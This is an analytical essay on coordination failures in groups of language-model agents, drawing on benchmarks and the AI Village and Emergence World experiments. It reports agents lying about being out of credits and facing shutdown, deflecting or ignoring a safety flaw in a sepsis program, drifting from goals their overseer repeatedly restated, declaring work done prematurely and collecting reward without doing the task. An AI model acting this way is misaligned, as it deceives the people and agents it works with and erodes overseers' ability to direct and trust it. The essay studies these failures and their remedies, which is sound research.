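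It is also unclear what $c$ would be for an agent. Acting uses up a turn or two, which is no obvious loss to the agent. The risk of overstepping its role may be a better equivalent. Unlike the players in the game, agents can also usually talk before they act.

People don't follow the formula closely either. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) summarises experiments in which individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but the groups typically didn't become less likely to get a volunteer. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) tested groups of 3 to about 100 people and found that even individual volunteering didn't fall steadily as groups grew.

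In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) asked people to give up $1 or $4 to help an unlucky group member, when one volunteer was enough. Depending on the amount and on whether donors got public recognition, 15 to 36 percent volunteered as soon as they could, apparently because they wanted to be the one who helped. Even at 15 percent, a group of ten has about an 80 percent chance of including such a person. Ten copies of one model may not include any, but a designer can instruct one copy to volunteer immediately.

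### Dining philosophers made of language models

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, had language models play the philosophers in Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem. At each step, an agent could grab its left or right fork, release what it held, or wait. Each agent saw only the two forks beside it and its own hunger and meals. An agent that got both forks ate automatically and put them down. An episode lasted up to 30 steps and counted as deadlocked if at any point every fork was taken and nobody could eat, or if the steps ran out before everyone had eaten enough.

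Five copies of the same model sat at each table, with no way to communicate.

| Model | Deadlocked, all acting at once | Deadlocked, taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 13.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0% |

No model did better than random moves. Each condition had only 20 or 30 episodes, so GPT-5.2 may be no worse than random, but the other models clearly are. Random players soon fall out of step with one another, whereas five copies of a model deadlock on the first step if they all reach for the left fork. Any philosopher could still have ended the deadlock by putting down a fork.

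Claude failed differently when taking turns. In its deadlocked episodes it spent about 36 percent of its actions waiting, compared with 11 percent for Gemini in episodes without deadlock. No philosopher held two forks before time ran out. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count these episodes as deadlocks but note that they involved no circular wait, so they are waiting loops in the sense used here.

They then tried to help Gemini, the worst performer when everyone acted at once. One round of messages before each move barely changed its deadlock rate (86.7 percent), but three rounds brought it to zero. A paragraph telling odd- and even-numbered philosophers to start with different forks also eliminated deadlock, as did advice to sometimes wait a turn or two before grabbing a fork. An instruction to think about what the others would do reduced the rate to 5 percent. Showing agents the past few steps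 made no detectable difference.

Increasing the number of philosophers from five to ten cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90 to 10 percent and Llama's from 76.7 to 16.7 percent. A full deadlock requires every philosopher to be holding exactly one fork, which is less likely with ten. Adding players has the opposite effect in the volunteer's dilemma, where one action is enough and each player becomes less likely to act as the group grows.

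Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol determines the outcome, "not the model's capability". Their results for Gemini support the claim about the protocol well. But ruling out capability goes too far, because they tested the messages and prompts only on that model, and the five models ranged from 25 to 90 percent under identical rules.

Agents can also avoid deadlock without making progress. In a follow-up with 630 episodes, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), the same researchers found that five Mistral-Small agents earned an average score of 0.827 without eating a single meal. The scoring rule gave a bonus for avoiding deadlock, even if no agent ate.

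### Groups that cannot agree on a number

A group can also wait for an agreement that never comes. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents a task that should have been easy. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on any one of those numbers. No agent benefited more from one number than from another. In each round, the agents broadcast a proposal with a reason and then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

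The agents could solve this almost at once by all announcing their numbers and then switching to the lowest. Yet only 41.6 percent of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement, and most failures were timeouts rather than agreements on an invalid number. The success rate fell from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with sixteen. Mentioning that saboteurs might be present, when there were none, reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent.

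Berdoz and colleagues tested only two small models. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 percent of runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent, so frontier models might find the game trivial.

Adding real saboteurs made agreement even rarer, again mostly by preventing a decision. Known algorithms guarantee that the honest members can agree if the group has at least $3B+1$ members, where $B$ is the number of saboteurs. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that agents working from prompts sometimes failed to agree even in groups well above that minimum.

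Agents don't stick to what they have agreed. In Paxos, a standard method for keeping copies of data consistent, a value becomes permanent once a majority accepts it. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that language-model agents instead keep revising their answers as they read each other's reasoning. A majority in one round may therefore be gone by the next. The paper also notes that the usual software makes every agent wait until all the others have finished a round, so one slow agent delays the rest.

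Across a wider range of tasks, groups agree too soon more often than they fail to settle on an answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies 2,677 run records with flawed group decisions. Agents settled too early in 1,913 of them and kept switching or splitting between answers in 834. Some records showed both problems.

### Work that every agent leaves to the others

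The volunteer's dilemma assumes that agents would act if alone but hold back in a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this with five Claude models. They gave the same job either to one agent or to a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and in the basic version the coders couldn't message one another.

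In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions called for catching at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both targets, so they had to choose between saving lives and limiting costs. Most combinations of model and team design had about 30 runs.

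With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the assembled program on real data, noticed that the program was missing patients, and tried to fix the problem. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents saw the problem and ignored it or explained it away, and others deflected it, which the researchers define as "this is bad and needs to be fixed, but X should do it". Averaged over the models, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to 4 once the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. That supports diffusion of responsibility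 as the cause, though the researchers observed the behaviours and didn't assign them at random.

They also tried changing the team.

| Change to the team | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Written safety specification and a safety lead | 31.8 |
| Safety lead only | 26.4 |
| Written safety specification only | 15.2 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) |

The safety lead was one of the coders, who was responsible for the whole program and allowed to edit any file. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Requiring coders to report concerns to the manager didn't reliably help either.

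The researchers also told every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem they saw, even in someone else's part. This didn't close the gap either. Each coder had much the same duty as the safety lead, but shared it with seven colleagues. The volunteer's dilemma would predict this result. The safety lead resembles the eager volunteers in the experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues, except that the lead was appointed.

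The explanation worked less well for a second job, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Teams again did worse, by 12 to 17 points for four of the models but by only 3 points for Mythos Preview. Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for only 16 percent of the average gap, and even that could be due to chance. Combining a specification with a lead was still the most reliable remedy. It was also the best remedy for teams of Opus 4.1 agents writing consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, where an independent ethics lead replaced the safety lead.

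These teams finished their programs and handed them in, so they weren't stuck in waiting loops, but they skipped a check that a single agent would more often have made. This gap between teams and single agents didn't consistently shrink or grow with the model's capability, so a stronger model may not solve the problem. However, all five models came from one developer, and other companies' models may divide responsibility differently.

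## Endless deliberation and not knowing when to stop

Groups caught in endless deliberation plan and check so much that they hardly get to the work, whereas the teams in the sepsis experiment checked their work too little.

One way to tell endless deliberation from useful planning is to check whether further discussion still changes what the group will do. This is a better test than length alone, since some jobs need weeks of preparation. If agents opening an online shop discuss whether they can ship to Europe, the answer affects the listing, but a later discussion of how to format the minutes of that conversation does not.

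The test can be written as a rough inequality. Suppose another round of discussion has a probability $p$ of changing what the group does, that the change would be worth $g$, and that the round costs $k$. The round is worth holding if

$$p\,g > k.$$

A 5 percent chance of finding a change that saves ten hours of work justifies up to half an hour of discussion. That chance usually falls as the discussion goes on, because the group has already found the big problems. The time and computation needed for each message don't fall, and in a group chat the computation grows with the number of members, since every message goes into everyone's prompt.

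The test for when to stop deliberating has to be based on actions, because agents can change a plan with every message without changing the first step any of them will take.

### The Global Data Mosaic

In August 2025 the four agents then in the AI Village had a three-day holiday. The organisers told them about an upcoming tool for asking humans to do things in the physical world, and encouraged them to think about how to use it.

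As Kozobarich tells it, Claude Opus 4 began by suggesting a collective artwork large enough to see from a satellite. Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this to something more feasible, a scavenger hunt for humans. That was the last time anyone made the idea smaller. The agents called each other's suggestions "brilliant" and "exceptionally well-conceived" and added more of their own. Five minutes later they had the Global Data Mosaic, which had eight main parts:

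- time capsules buried around the world
- a story passed from continent to continent
- readings from environmental sensors
- surveys of civic infrastructure
- QR codes at every location
- difficulty levels that depended on how many people were taking part in a region
- a launch that followed the sun through 24 time zones
- a zoomable collage of the whole world

OpenAI's o3 immediately started a flowchart of how the data would move. The flowchart included an analytics dashboard, three datasets, automatically generated location codes, and a way to submit by email if the main route failed.

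Each step followed from the one before. A scavenger hunt needs locations, and codes make a list of locations easier to manage. Once people are sending in material from those locations, someone will want a dashboard, and a backup route is sensible because some submissions will fail. Kozobarich blames the accumulation of these steps, and quotes Claude Sonnet 4.6 as saying that agents tend to drift toward "locally-sensible actions that are globally thesis-inconsistent".

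Sensible additions can make a project likely to fail. If a project needs all eight of its parts to work, and each has a 90 percent chance of working, the project has a 43 percent chance of working ($0.9^8 \approx 0.43$). An agent proposing the eighth part sees only a useful feature that will probably work.

The agents never removed a feature because adding one took a single message, while removing one meant rejecting an idea the group had just praised. That is hard for models with the agreeableness that Park and colleagues saw in Smallville. The agents also had no budget to force a choice between features, and none of them would have to do the work, such as burying a time capsule.

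AI Digest's own account of the holiday, also a summary written by a model, gives a different beginning, in which o3 proposed the scavenger hunt and the agents first settled on a "One Photo Challenge", where each person would take one photo in response to a prompt. The agents spent hours on prompt libraries, curation rules and a Twitter strategy, and the challenge grew into the Mosaic on the second day. The five minutes in Kozobarich's account may have been one burst of brainstorming within this longer process.

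According to AI Digest, on the second day o3 made a Google Form for people's photos and readings of temperature, noise and air quality. The link worked for o3 but gave everyone else an error page. The agents tried four different addresses that day. Meanwhile, although there were no submissions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote documentation, code to process them and a dashboard design, and Claude Opus 4 built another dashboard to monitor them.

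On the third day, a human found the right link and pasted it into the chat. The form now opened, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet could type in it, apparently because the others had a different version of Firefox. The agents had already announced a launch date of 20 August. They ended the holiday preparing a report on the browser problem for the help desk.

The tool for asking humans had gone live that same morning, and Gemini immediately used it to ask someone to photograph their surroundings. It received a picture of a garden with yellow, pink and white flowers. The original idea of the One Photo Challenge was for one person to take one photo for an agent, and this exchange had done that without a form or dashboard.

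The agents had an excuse for the first two days, because they couldn't ask anyone for a photo yet and could do little besides plan. It was also a holiday, so they were free to plan whatever they liked. But they could have tested the form before building two dashboards for its data. However much they discussed the dashboards, the next useful step was still to get one submission through.

### Reassuring donors instead of finding them

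The Village later ran a fundraiser for the medical charity Doctors Without Borders, and this time the agents had a measurable goal. They worried that people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AI. Their motto was "Verify the rails, not the custodians," and according to Kozobarich, they decided to rely on official donation links and public receipts so that donors wouldn't have to trust the agents.

This was a good decision, because a donor who pays the charity directly doesn't need to know much about whoever posted the link. But the agents kept building and promoting their verification procedures, and put more effort into that than into reaching people who might give.

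The money a campaign raises is roughly the number of people it reaches, times the share who give, times the average gift. Verification can raise the share who give, but that share can't exceed 100%, and an official link has probably already removed much of the distrust. If fifty people have seen an appeal, a better receipt page can at most persuade those of the fifty who haven't given. The number of people reached has far more room to grow.

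Outreach was harder for these agents because they had rules against contacting strangers and were hesitant about opening social media accounts. Kozobarich accounts for this but still concludes that they treated proof as the bottleneck when they could have done more to find donors. She doesn't give the amount raised, so it is hard to tell how much the extra checking reduced donations.

The same thing happened with the Mosaic. When the useful action was blocked or awkward, the agents turned to preparation they could do by themselves, such as writing more documentation, which an agent can nearly always do. The work was competent, so it was easy to mistake for progress.

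### A constitution that grew fiftyfold

Rule-making can grow in the same way. Andy Hall, a Stanford political scientist who runs the research lab Free Systems, describes an example in the lab's *Training AI to Govern for Us*.

Hall gave a group of Claude agents different goals and personalities and a fixed pool of tokens to divide in each session. Together the agents wanted more tokens than the pool contained, so they had to compromise. They could propose, debate, amend and vote on policies. Hall also encouraged them to design their own constitution as they went along.

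After twelve sessions, the constitution had grown from under 200 words to almost 10,000. The agents spent nearly all their time in full meetings on procedural amendments and little on policy. Their language became so legalistic that they raised concerns about loopholes they could no longer track.

The agents also noticed the larger problem. Kozobarich quotes their warning against getting "bogged down in process at the expense of action", but it didn't stop them. In a chamber where agents usually respond to a problem by drafting a rule, a complaint about having too many rules can easily lead to another rule.

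The shortage of tokens may have made this worse. Any way of dividing them leaves somebody with less than they wanted, while an amendment about the order of speakers takes tokens from nobody, so agents trained to be agreeable may find it much easier to agree on procedure. Hall doesn't test this explanation.

The agents may also have had little to lose by failing to decide. Hall and his colleagues later ran a different legislature in class, where each of thirty students had an agent with 100 tokens to spend on deals over votes. They concluded that the agents talked about their token balances but "did not actually care", because the tokens weren't connected to anything real. Hall's earlier agents may have been just as indifferent to their pool.

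The classroom agents voted on three fixed proposals and had no constitution to write. They failed in a different way, with many of them bribing agents that were already going to vote their way. Whether procedure keeps growing may therefore depend on whether agents can rewrite their own rules, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

Hall's short account of the first experiment omits the number of agents, the version of Claude and the number of policies passed, and the experiment had no comparison group without a constitution. Some of the drafting was assigned work, because Hall had asked for a constitution. But the agents were also supposed to allocate tokens, and by the twelfth session rule-making had crowded that out.

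Software can prevent this by limiting the time agents spend on rules. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents that played simple games could amend their constitution only once every ten turns. Each could propose at most two amendments, and they voted immediately, without debate. An 80-turn game therefore had eight rounds of rule-making, which couldn't use up the turns meant for playing, however long the constitution became.

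### Was the Claude town governing itself?

The ten Claude agents in Emergence World are a harder case. In 15 days they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and added 32 articles to their constitution, more than twice as many as any other town added. Akkil and colleagues mention articles on taxing inaction, accountability for wagers, and standards of falsifiability, the principle that claims should be open to disproof.

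About 98 percent of the votes on the 58 proposals were in favour, and roughly seven votes were against. A proposal needed 70 percent approval to pass, so opposition can have stopped at most a handful. Akkil and colleagues consider 55 to 85 percent in favour healthy and anything higher rubber-stamping.

The first reason to call this a failure is that the laws seem to have produced little. Agents could write code for new tools and have the town approve them, but this town added only one, phase_transition_scanner, and used it six times. The town also had the power to create new agents but never used it.

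The town also had more confirmed lies than any other, with 18 in 15 days. In each case, an agent told others that it had no credits and was about to shut down, while the town's ledger showed that it still had some. The agents lied even though deception was against the rules from the start and they were writing further rules about evidence. The comparison with other towns is a little unfair, because the Grok agents, for instance, had only about four days.

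However, all ten agents survived and none committed a crime. Of the three towns with survivors, this one had the most equal distribution of credits. Besides voting, at least three agents visited 88 percent of the buildings, and at least three used 73 percent of the standard tools. The agents also published 249 posts, most of them long. Akkil and colleagues interpret the high number of votes as a sign of "active rather than nominal engagement" and describe the result as stable government.

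A high approval rate can also have a harmless explanation. Agents may settle their disagreements before a proposal reaches a vote, and a town may create no new members because it doesn't need any.

How the agents came to agree matters, though, because a consensus may reflect only one agent's judgment. Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* describes this as herding, in which one agent takes the lead and the others follow. As a partial remedy, a researcher at the lab built a system in which three agents must each commit to a prediction before seeing the others' answers. Secret votes like these would have shown whether the Claude agents were following one another, but they would not have made ten copies of the same model independent.

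The agents in the Claude town still found enough time to earn credits, recharge and explore. Because their meetings didn't displace what they needed to do to survive, the town was not a case of endless deliberation under the definition used here. In Hall's group, by contrast, policy work nearly disappeared.

There is some reason to doubt that the 32 articles did any good. In the mixed town, the two agents that used Claude committed only three violations in 8,168 actions, although they lived under different new laws and among agents that committed theft and arson. Claude agents apparently follow basic rules wherever they are, so their own town was probably peaceful more because of the model than because of the constitution. The Gemini town added 12 articles and voted in the healthy range, but its crimes kept rising for the full 15 days.

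Running the Claude town again with the town hall closed would directly test whether its laws mattered. *Internal vs. External* has a similar control condition, in which agents play the same games with no constitution and no way to write one. If the Claude agents lived just as long and as peacefully without their laws, the legislation was mostly a pastime, but if they began to quarrel or starve, it was helping them in ways the published indicators don't capture.

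### No signal for "done"

A program that sorts a list can check whether the list is in order and then stop. Agents have no such check for goals like raising money, designing a project for humans or writing a good constitution. Kozobarich argues that they then make up their own signs of completion, and often choose bad ones.

Claude Opus 4.6, one of the Village's agents, called stopping "the hardest skill for an agent" and wrote that the developer's most important decision is when the agent should go quiet. A long document or a full set of checks feels like an achievement, but an agent can always add another section or check the checks.

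The same lack of a signal can make agents stop too soon. In what Kozobarich calls premature closure, an agent declares a task complete without revisiting the goal's purpose or considering whether the result is any good. It may treat the job as finished because it has produced a file with the right name.

Agents also copy one another's decisions to stop. When one agent in the Village announces that it is wrapping up for the day, others do the same, even though their own work may be unfinished. CAMEL's agents similarly answered one goodbye with another.

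Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped early for another reason. Technical problems kept breaking its short sessions, and it repeatedly promised that this time it would make progress. Then it quit 80 minutes before the end of the day. Kozobarich interprets this as avoiding failure. A memory full of broken sessions may also have made another attempt look pointless, which would be a more reasonable motive. Sonnet 4.5 needed repeated nudges to start working again.

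Both errors can occur in the same project. In Emergence World's mixed town, where only three of the ten agents survived, the agents passed a proposal to create a new member called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared, and Akkil and colleagues found no record in the logs that a new agent was created. The survivors still spent several days preparing for its arrival. They passed a Seventh Node Welcome Protocol and an act to preserve the town's founding history, and two of them published a welcome letter titled *Your Arrival Changes Everything*.

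The agents took the word "implemented" to mean that the essential step was finished, so they had no reason to go back to it. The welcome had no clear end, so they could keep improving it. Checking the town's list of residents would have corrected both mistakes, since Lux's name wasn't on it.

The Village automatically nudges idle agents to keep them from stopping too early, but this makes them more likely to continue after they have finished. Inactivity triggers a nudge whether an agent has given up or completed its work. With a shorter delay before each nudge, fewer agents abandon unfinished work, but more of those with nothing useful left to do will find something to add. A longer delay has the reverse effect. Changing the delay can't reduce both errors at once because it gives the agents no new information about whether they have reached the goal.

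## Distraction: leaving the goal for something else

Distracted agents work on something other than the assigned goal, though nobody with authority over the goal decided to change it. They may do this other work well. Agents caught in endless deliberation, by contrast, are still preparing for the assigned goal. In the AI Village only the organisers can change the goal, so a detour still counts as distraction when all the agents agree to it.

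An agent can stop working directly on its goal without being distracted. If it reads other people's blogs for an hour before starting its own, it is exploring, because what it learns may change what it writes. It may also have a good reason to change its plan while keeping the goal. In May 2025, while the Village's agents were organising a live event, o3 proposed paying for the venue with a shared credit card. Binksmith told the agents that no such card existed, and according to AI Digest they switched to crowdfunding and ticket sales.

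Misunderstanding the goal is harder to tell apart from distraction. In November 2025 Binksmith asked each agent to "join the blogosphere" by writing posts in reply to other bloggers. AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 instead led a campaign to post one anecdote about faulty visitor statistics in about 50 places on other people's data blogs. Haiku probably misunderstood the goal rather than abandoned it. One check is to ask the agent to state its goal. An agent that has misunderstood the goal will state it wrongly, while a distracted agent can often state it correctly even while working on something else.

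### Documents nobody needed

When Binksmith checked on the four agents in May 2025, he usually found at least three of them writing Google Docs, and they were often stuck trying to share or open one. Sharing a document requires a link with the right permissions, and a broken link gives the agents an error to investigate and report. They could have avoided all of this by posting the text in the chat.

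Binksmith told them to do that, and they saved his instruction in their memories with a "do-not-prune" flag. That same week, GPT-4.1 tried to make slides comparing venues, but its office software kept opening a spreadsheet. The model documented the problem at length while viewers begged it to stop repeating itself, and finished the session without any slides.

The flag didn't end the habit. In September the agents had to debate one another in the chat, and immediately began writing elaborate Google Docs to prepare. On the second day Binksmith again advised them to stay in the chat. The newer agents had never received the instruction from May, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were there both times.

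### The debate week

The September debates ran from the 1st to the 5th. AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges*, another summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, lists ten completed debates, on subjects from universal basic income to autonomous weapons. The agents also forfeited many speeches because they had given speakers only 30 seconds to begin, which was too short for agents busy preparing on their computers. Agents are also poor at keeping track of time, which caused some of the forfeits.

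A much clearer case of distraction followed. The agents had been reporting faults in their software, and on 3 September Binksmith reminded them that their goal was to debate. He said nearly all their earlier "bugs" had been misclicks or misunderstandings. The agents spent most of the last two days building bug trackers, testing supposed faults and writing memos about them. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly tried and failed to file a report on the state of the platform, and treated this as further proof that the platform was broken.

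The agents failed to reproduce 48 percent of the bugs they tested. That is too few to strongly support Binksmith's view that the agents were to blame for almost all the bugs, though Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that it "strongly validates" this view, and the summary agrees. Retesting also can't reliably separate real bugs from agents' mistakes, because an intermittent fault may not recur and two agents can make the same misclick. The debates took place in the chat, so the agents could have continued them whether or not their other software worked.

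### The build pipeline

The blogging goal began on 17 November 2025, and by that evening seven agents had published a first post. Meanwhile, o3 returned to poverty-etl, a code project left over from an October goal to reduce global poverty. A service called GitHub Actions ran the code automatically after each change, and the runs kept failing.

The trouble began in a settings file written in YAML, a format in which a misplaced space can cause a failure. The agents corrected the indentation and then found tabs where there should have been spaces. Next they ran into missing software, and then missing login credentials. At least 17 runs failed in a row. For part of this time, o3 was editing a copy of the file in a duplicate folder, so its corrections never reached the project.

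Several agents dropped their blogs to help. By 27 November, o3 and GPT-5 had published nothing since the first day, and GPT-5.1 had published nothing since the 19th. The Claude Opus and Sonnet models and Gemini 2.5 Pro each published a post on the 27th, so the distraction did not stop all blogging. Claude Opus 4.5, which had joined two days earlier, wrote a post about the debugging. By Tekofsky's count, Opus 4.5 gained 98 subscribers in a week, more than any other agent.

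The agents still lacked the credentials when the goal ended on 28 November, and a working pipeline would not have helped anyone's blog. AI Digest reports in its summary that the debugging lasted nine days, but dates the main crisis to 24–26 November.

### How agents get distracted

A colleague's request for help with a settings file appears in an agent's prompt as text, just like the goal, but it is more recent and more specific about what to do next. The model has to infer from the wording who has the authority to instruct it.

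Developers train models to give more weight to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top, than to later messages from users. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that managed a fictional investment fund. The system prompt told them to maximise profit, and the next message, from a user, told them to minimise emissions. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in all ten runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user.

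Old goals can also remain in an agent's memory. The organisers had ended the poverty goal, but o3 still had the project and a list of its problems. AI Digest's *o3* describes a similar, earlier case from August. In dozens of sessions from the 11th to the 22nd, o3 scrolled through a spreadsheet's version history to find an old entry, even though the sidebar kept jumping back. The sheet held scores from an earlier benchmark goal, and by the 18th the Village had apparently moved on to playing games.

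Experiments show the same problem on a smaller scale. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks in which the user revised or withdrew instructions. The average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more outdated material. In a separate test, the average rose from 0.367 to 0.467 when the software kept a list of current requirements.

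Menon and colleagues also replaced the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, although the prompt no longer contained that instruction. The record of their own earlier trades remained, but it may not have been the only cause, because the simulation also included messages in favour of profit. The version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons step by step usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

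Easy, measurable work tends to displace vague work. When a run fails, the error message suggests the next step, and the agent soon learns whether its correction worked. An agent trying to find readers has no such clear guidance. Tekofsky reports that o3 and GPT-5 neglected assigned goals to work on spreadsheets "for weeks on end". GPT-5 also added screenshots and digital fingerprints of files to prove what it had done. According to AI Digest's *GPT-5*, Binksmith eventually had to intervene.

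A useful subtask can distract an agent in the same way. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, call this goal drift. In their example, an agent has to identify an actress to answer a question. It finds her in its first search, then makes three more searches about the same film. In a team, an agent that checks answers may keep rejecting correct ones because it puts its own standard of certainty ahead of finishing the task.

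Finally, one persistent agent can redirect the rest. AI Digest counted 192 requests from o3 to other agents. The others agreed 96 percent of the time and followed through 71 percent of the time. They made only 51 requests of o3, which agreed to all of them. o3's influence may therefore have come from asking more often, in a group that agreed to almost every request, rather than from being unusually persuasive.

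A model can even pick up another's drift by reading its log. Menon and colleagues measured this in the investment simulation, which Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Technical Report*. At step $t$,

$$\text{drift}_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}},$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ the money in stocks that work against it, and $B_{\text{total}}$ the whole budget. If the agent has invested everything, drift is simply the share in the wrong stocks.

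The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps when they ran the task from the start, even while receiving messages that urged them to abandon their goal. But Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift of the older GPT-4o-mini when they took over from it partway through. In a harder version, where the agent had to change goals midway, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the models recovered well in a second simulation, about sorting hospital patients, so the effect depends a good deal on the task.

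This measure would miss much of what happened in the Village. The original simulation also pressured agents with distracting requests from coworkers, but Menon and colleagues left these out because they led to long exchanges and had little effect on the investments. An agent could spend most of its time answering coworkers and still have a drift score of zero, as long as its whole budget was in the right stocks.

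### Were the agents gullible?

During the blogging week, Zack M. Davis, a reader of Claude Opus 4.5's blog, asked the model whether its training made it too gullible for long tasks. Developers train chatbots to do what the text in front of them asks. This works well when the text comes from one user who is entitled to give instructions. But an agent pursuing a goal for weeks also reads websites and messages from colleagues and strangers. If it treats requests from these sources as instructions, any of them can divert it, and a longer task gives more people the chance to do so.

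One of Davis's two examples was the build pipeline. In the other, a reader told Opus 4.5 that it was vital to remember a line by W. B. Yeats. The agent saved the line in its memory under a heading marked critical, though it had no reason to believe this stranger.

The pipeline fits the argument fairly well, since agents left their own blogs to help a colleague. Opus 4.5 and others later described themselves as gullible, but this is weak evidence because Davis had suggested the diagnosis, and a model that readily agrees with people would probably agree with that too. The argument explains the helpers better than it explains o3. AI Digest's account doesn't mention anyone asking o3 to go back to the poverty project.

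Gullibility explains the debate week less well. Binksmith, who had full authority over the goal, repeatedly told the agents to debate, but they carried on with the bugs. When an outsider emailed them in Russian telling them to start debating, they found the message suspicious, checked with Binksmith and refused to act on it, although they were already supposed to be debating. They could evidently consider who was giving an instruction. In May, too, the agents had accepted Binksmith's instruction about documents but failed to keep to it.

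A narrower version of the argument fits these cases better. Agents seem to give too much weight to recent, specific requests from familiar colleagues and too little to general instructions from days or months ago. Their own notes can also divert them, as Gemini's reports of faults did. Davis could reply that a note in memory is just more text that the model follows, but the term "gullibility" would then describe almost anything an agent does.

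The experiments by Menon and colleagues also count against a single explanation for drift, because giving priority to the system prompt didn't reliably keep an agent on its goal. Qwen3-235B prioritized the system prompt more reliably than any model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it drifted easily. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user over the system prompt, but they reliably switched to the new goal when the researchers replaced the old one.

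A group needs its members to help one another, so making agents ignore their colleagues would be a poor remedy. The agents in the blogging week needed to ask whether fixing the pipeline would help anyone's blog, and whether o3 had the authority to change the goal.

### Debates that get worse as they go on

In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) studied a related failure they call problem drift. They had three agents with different expert roles discuss a problem for seven rounds, and recorded the group's answer after each one. All three agents ran on the same model, Llama 3.1 70B in the main experiments. In 99 percent of debates the agents first agreed on an answer within two rounds, so most of the discussion came after they had first agreed.

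If $s_r$ is the score of the answer after round $r$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change in that round is

$$F_r = s_r - s_{r-1}.$$

A negative value means the answer got worse. Adding up the changes from round 2 to round 7 gives $s_7 - s_1$, the difference between the final answer's score and the first's. A debate recovers if its score returns to at least its level before the drift.

| Task | Drifted at some point | Recovered, of those that drifted | Ended better than round 1 | Ended worse |
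|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 88.6% | 19.8% | 26.5% | 69.5% |
| Translation | 76.3% | 8.5% | 13.2% | 69.9% |
| Summarising news | 74.6% | 19.0% | 37.9% | 54.1% |
| Following detailed instructions | 20.8% | 44.7% | 6.1% | 11.8% |
| Mathematical word problems | 8.4% | 39.1% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Questions needing several steps | 6.6% | 18.5% | 3.7% | 5.8% |

Becker and colleagues tested ten tasks, and in every one more debates got worse than improved. The high drift figures for writing tasks should be read with care, because even a tiny drop in score counts as drift. Those scores measure how closely a text matches a reference answer, so a harmless change of wording can lower them. Drift was much rarer on multiple-choice questions but more serious, because an agent that changes a correct choice gets the whole question wrong.

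Eight human experts examined excerpts from 170 drifting debates to find the causes, and could choose more than one for each debate. The most common was a lack of progress, in 60 cases, followed by poor feedback in 45 and a lack of clarity in 43. In 35 cases, the experts found that agents went off topic or otherwise failed to follow the task. They saw none of the listed problems in 29 cases.

In most cases of problem drift, the agents kept discussing the assigned problem, so they were not distracted in the sense used here. They had already agreed on an answer but had to keep talking for several more rounds, so they repeated themselves, criticised details and made small, harmful changes. Giving them a reason to stop would probably help more than reminding them of the topic.

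### Losing a correct program

In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, a study by Gothenburg researchers, agents left the topic. Twelve pairs, each with a Designer and a Programmer, had to write a game based on the Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two. They could continue for up to 10,000 exchanges. Four pairs wrote a correct program at the start, but three of them lost it, after 3, 21 and 69 exchanges, and never returned to a correct solution. The other eight pairs never found one.

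The Programmer usually guided the conversation to a correct program, after which the Designer usually brought up related subjects, such as binomial coefficients and C header files. The Designer's prompt may have encouraged this, because it called for design suggestions and there was no instruction to stop once the program worked.

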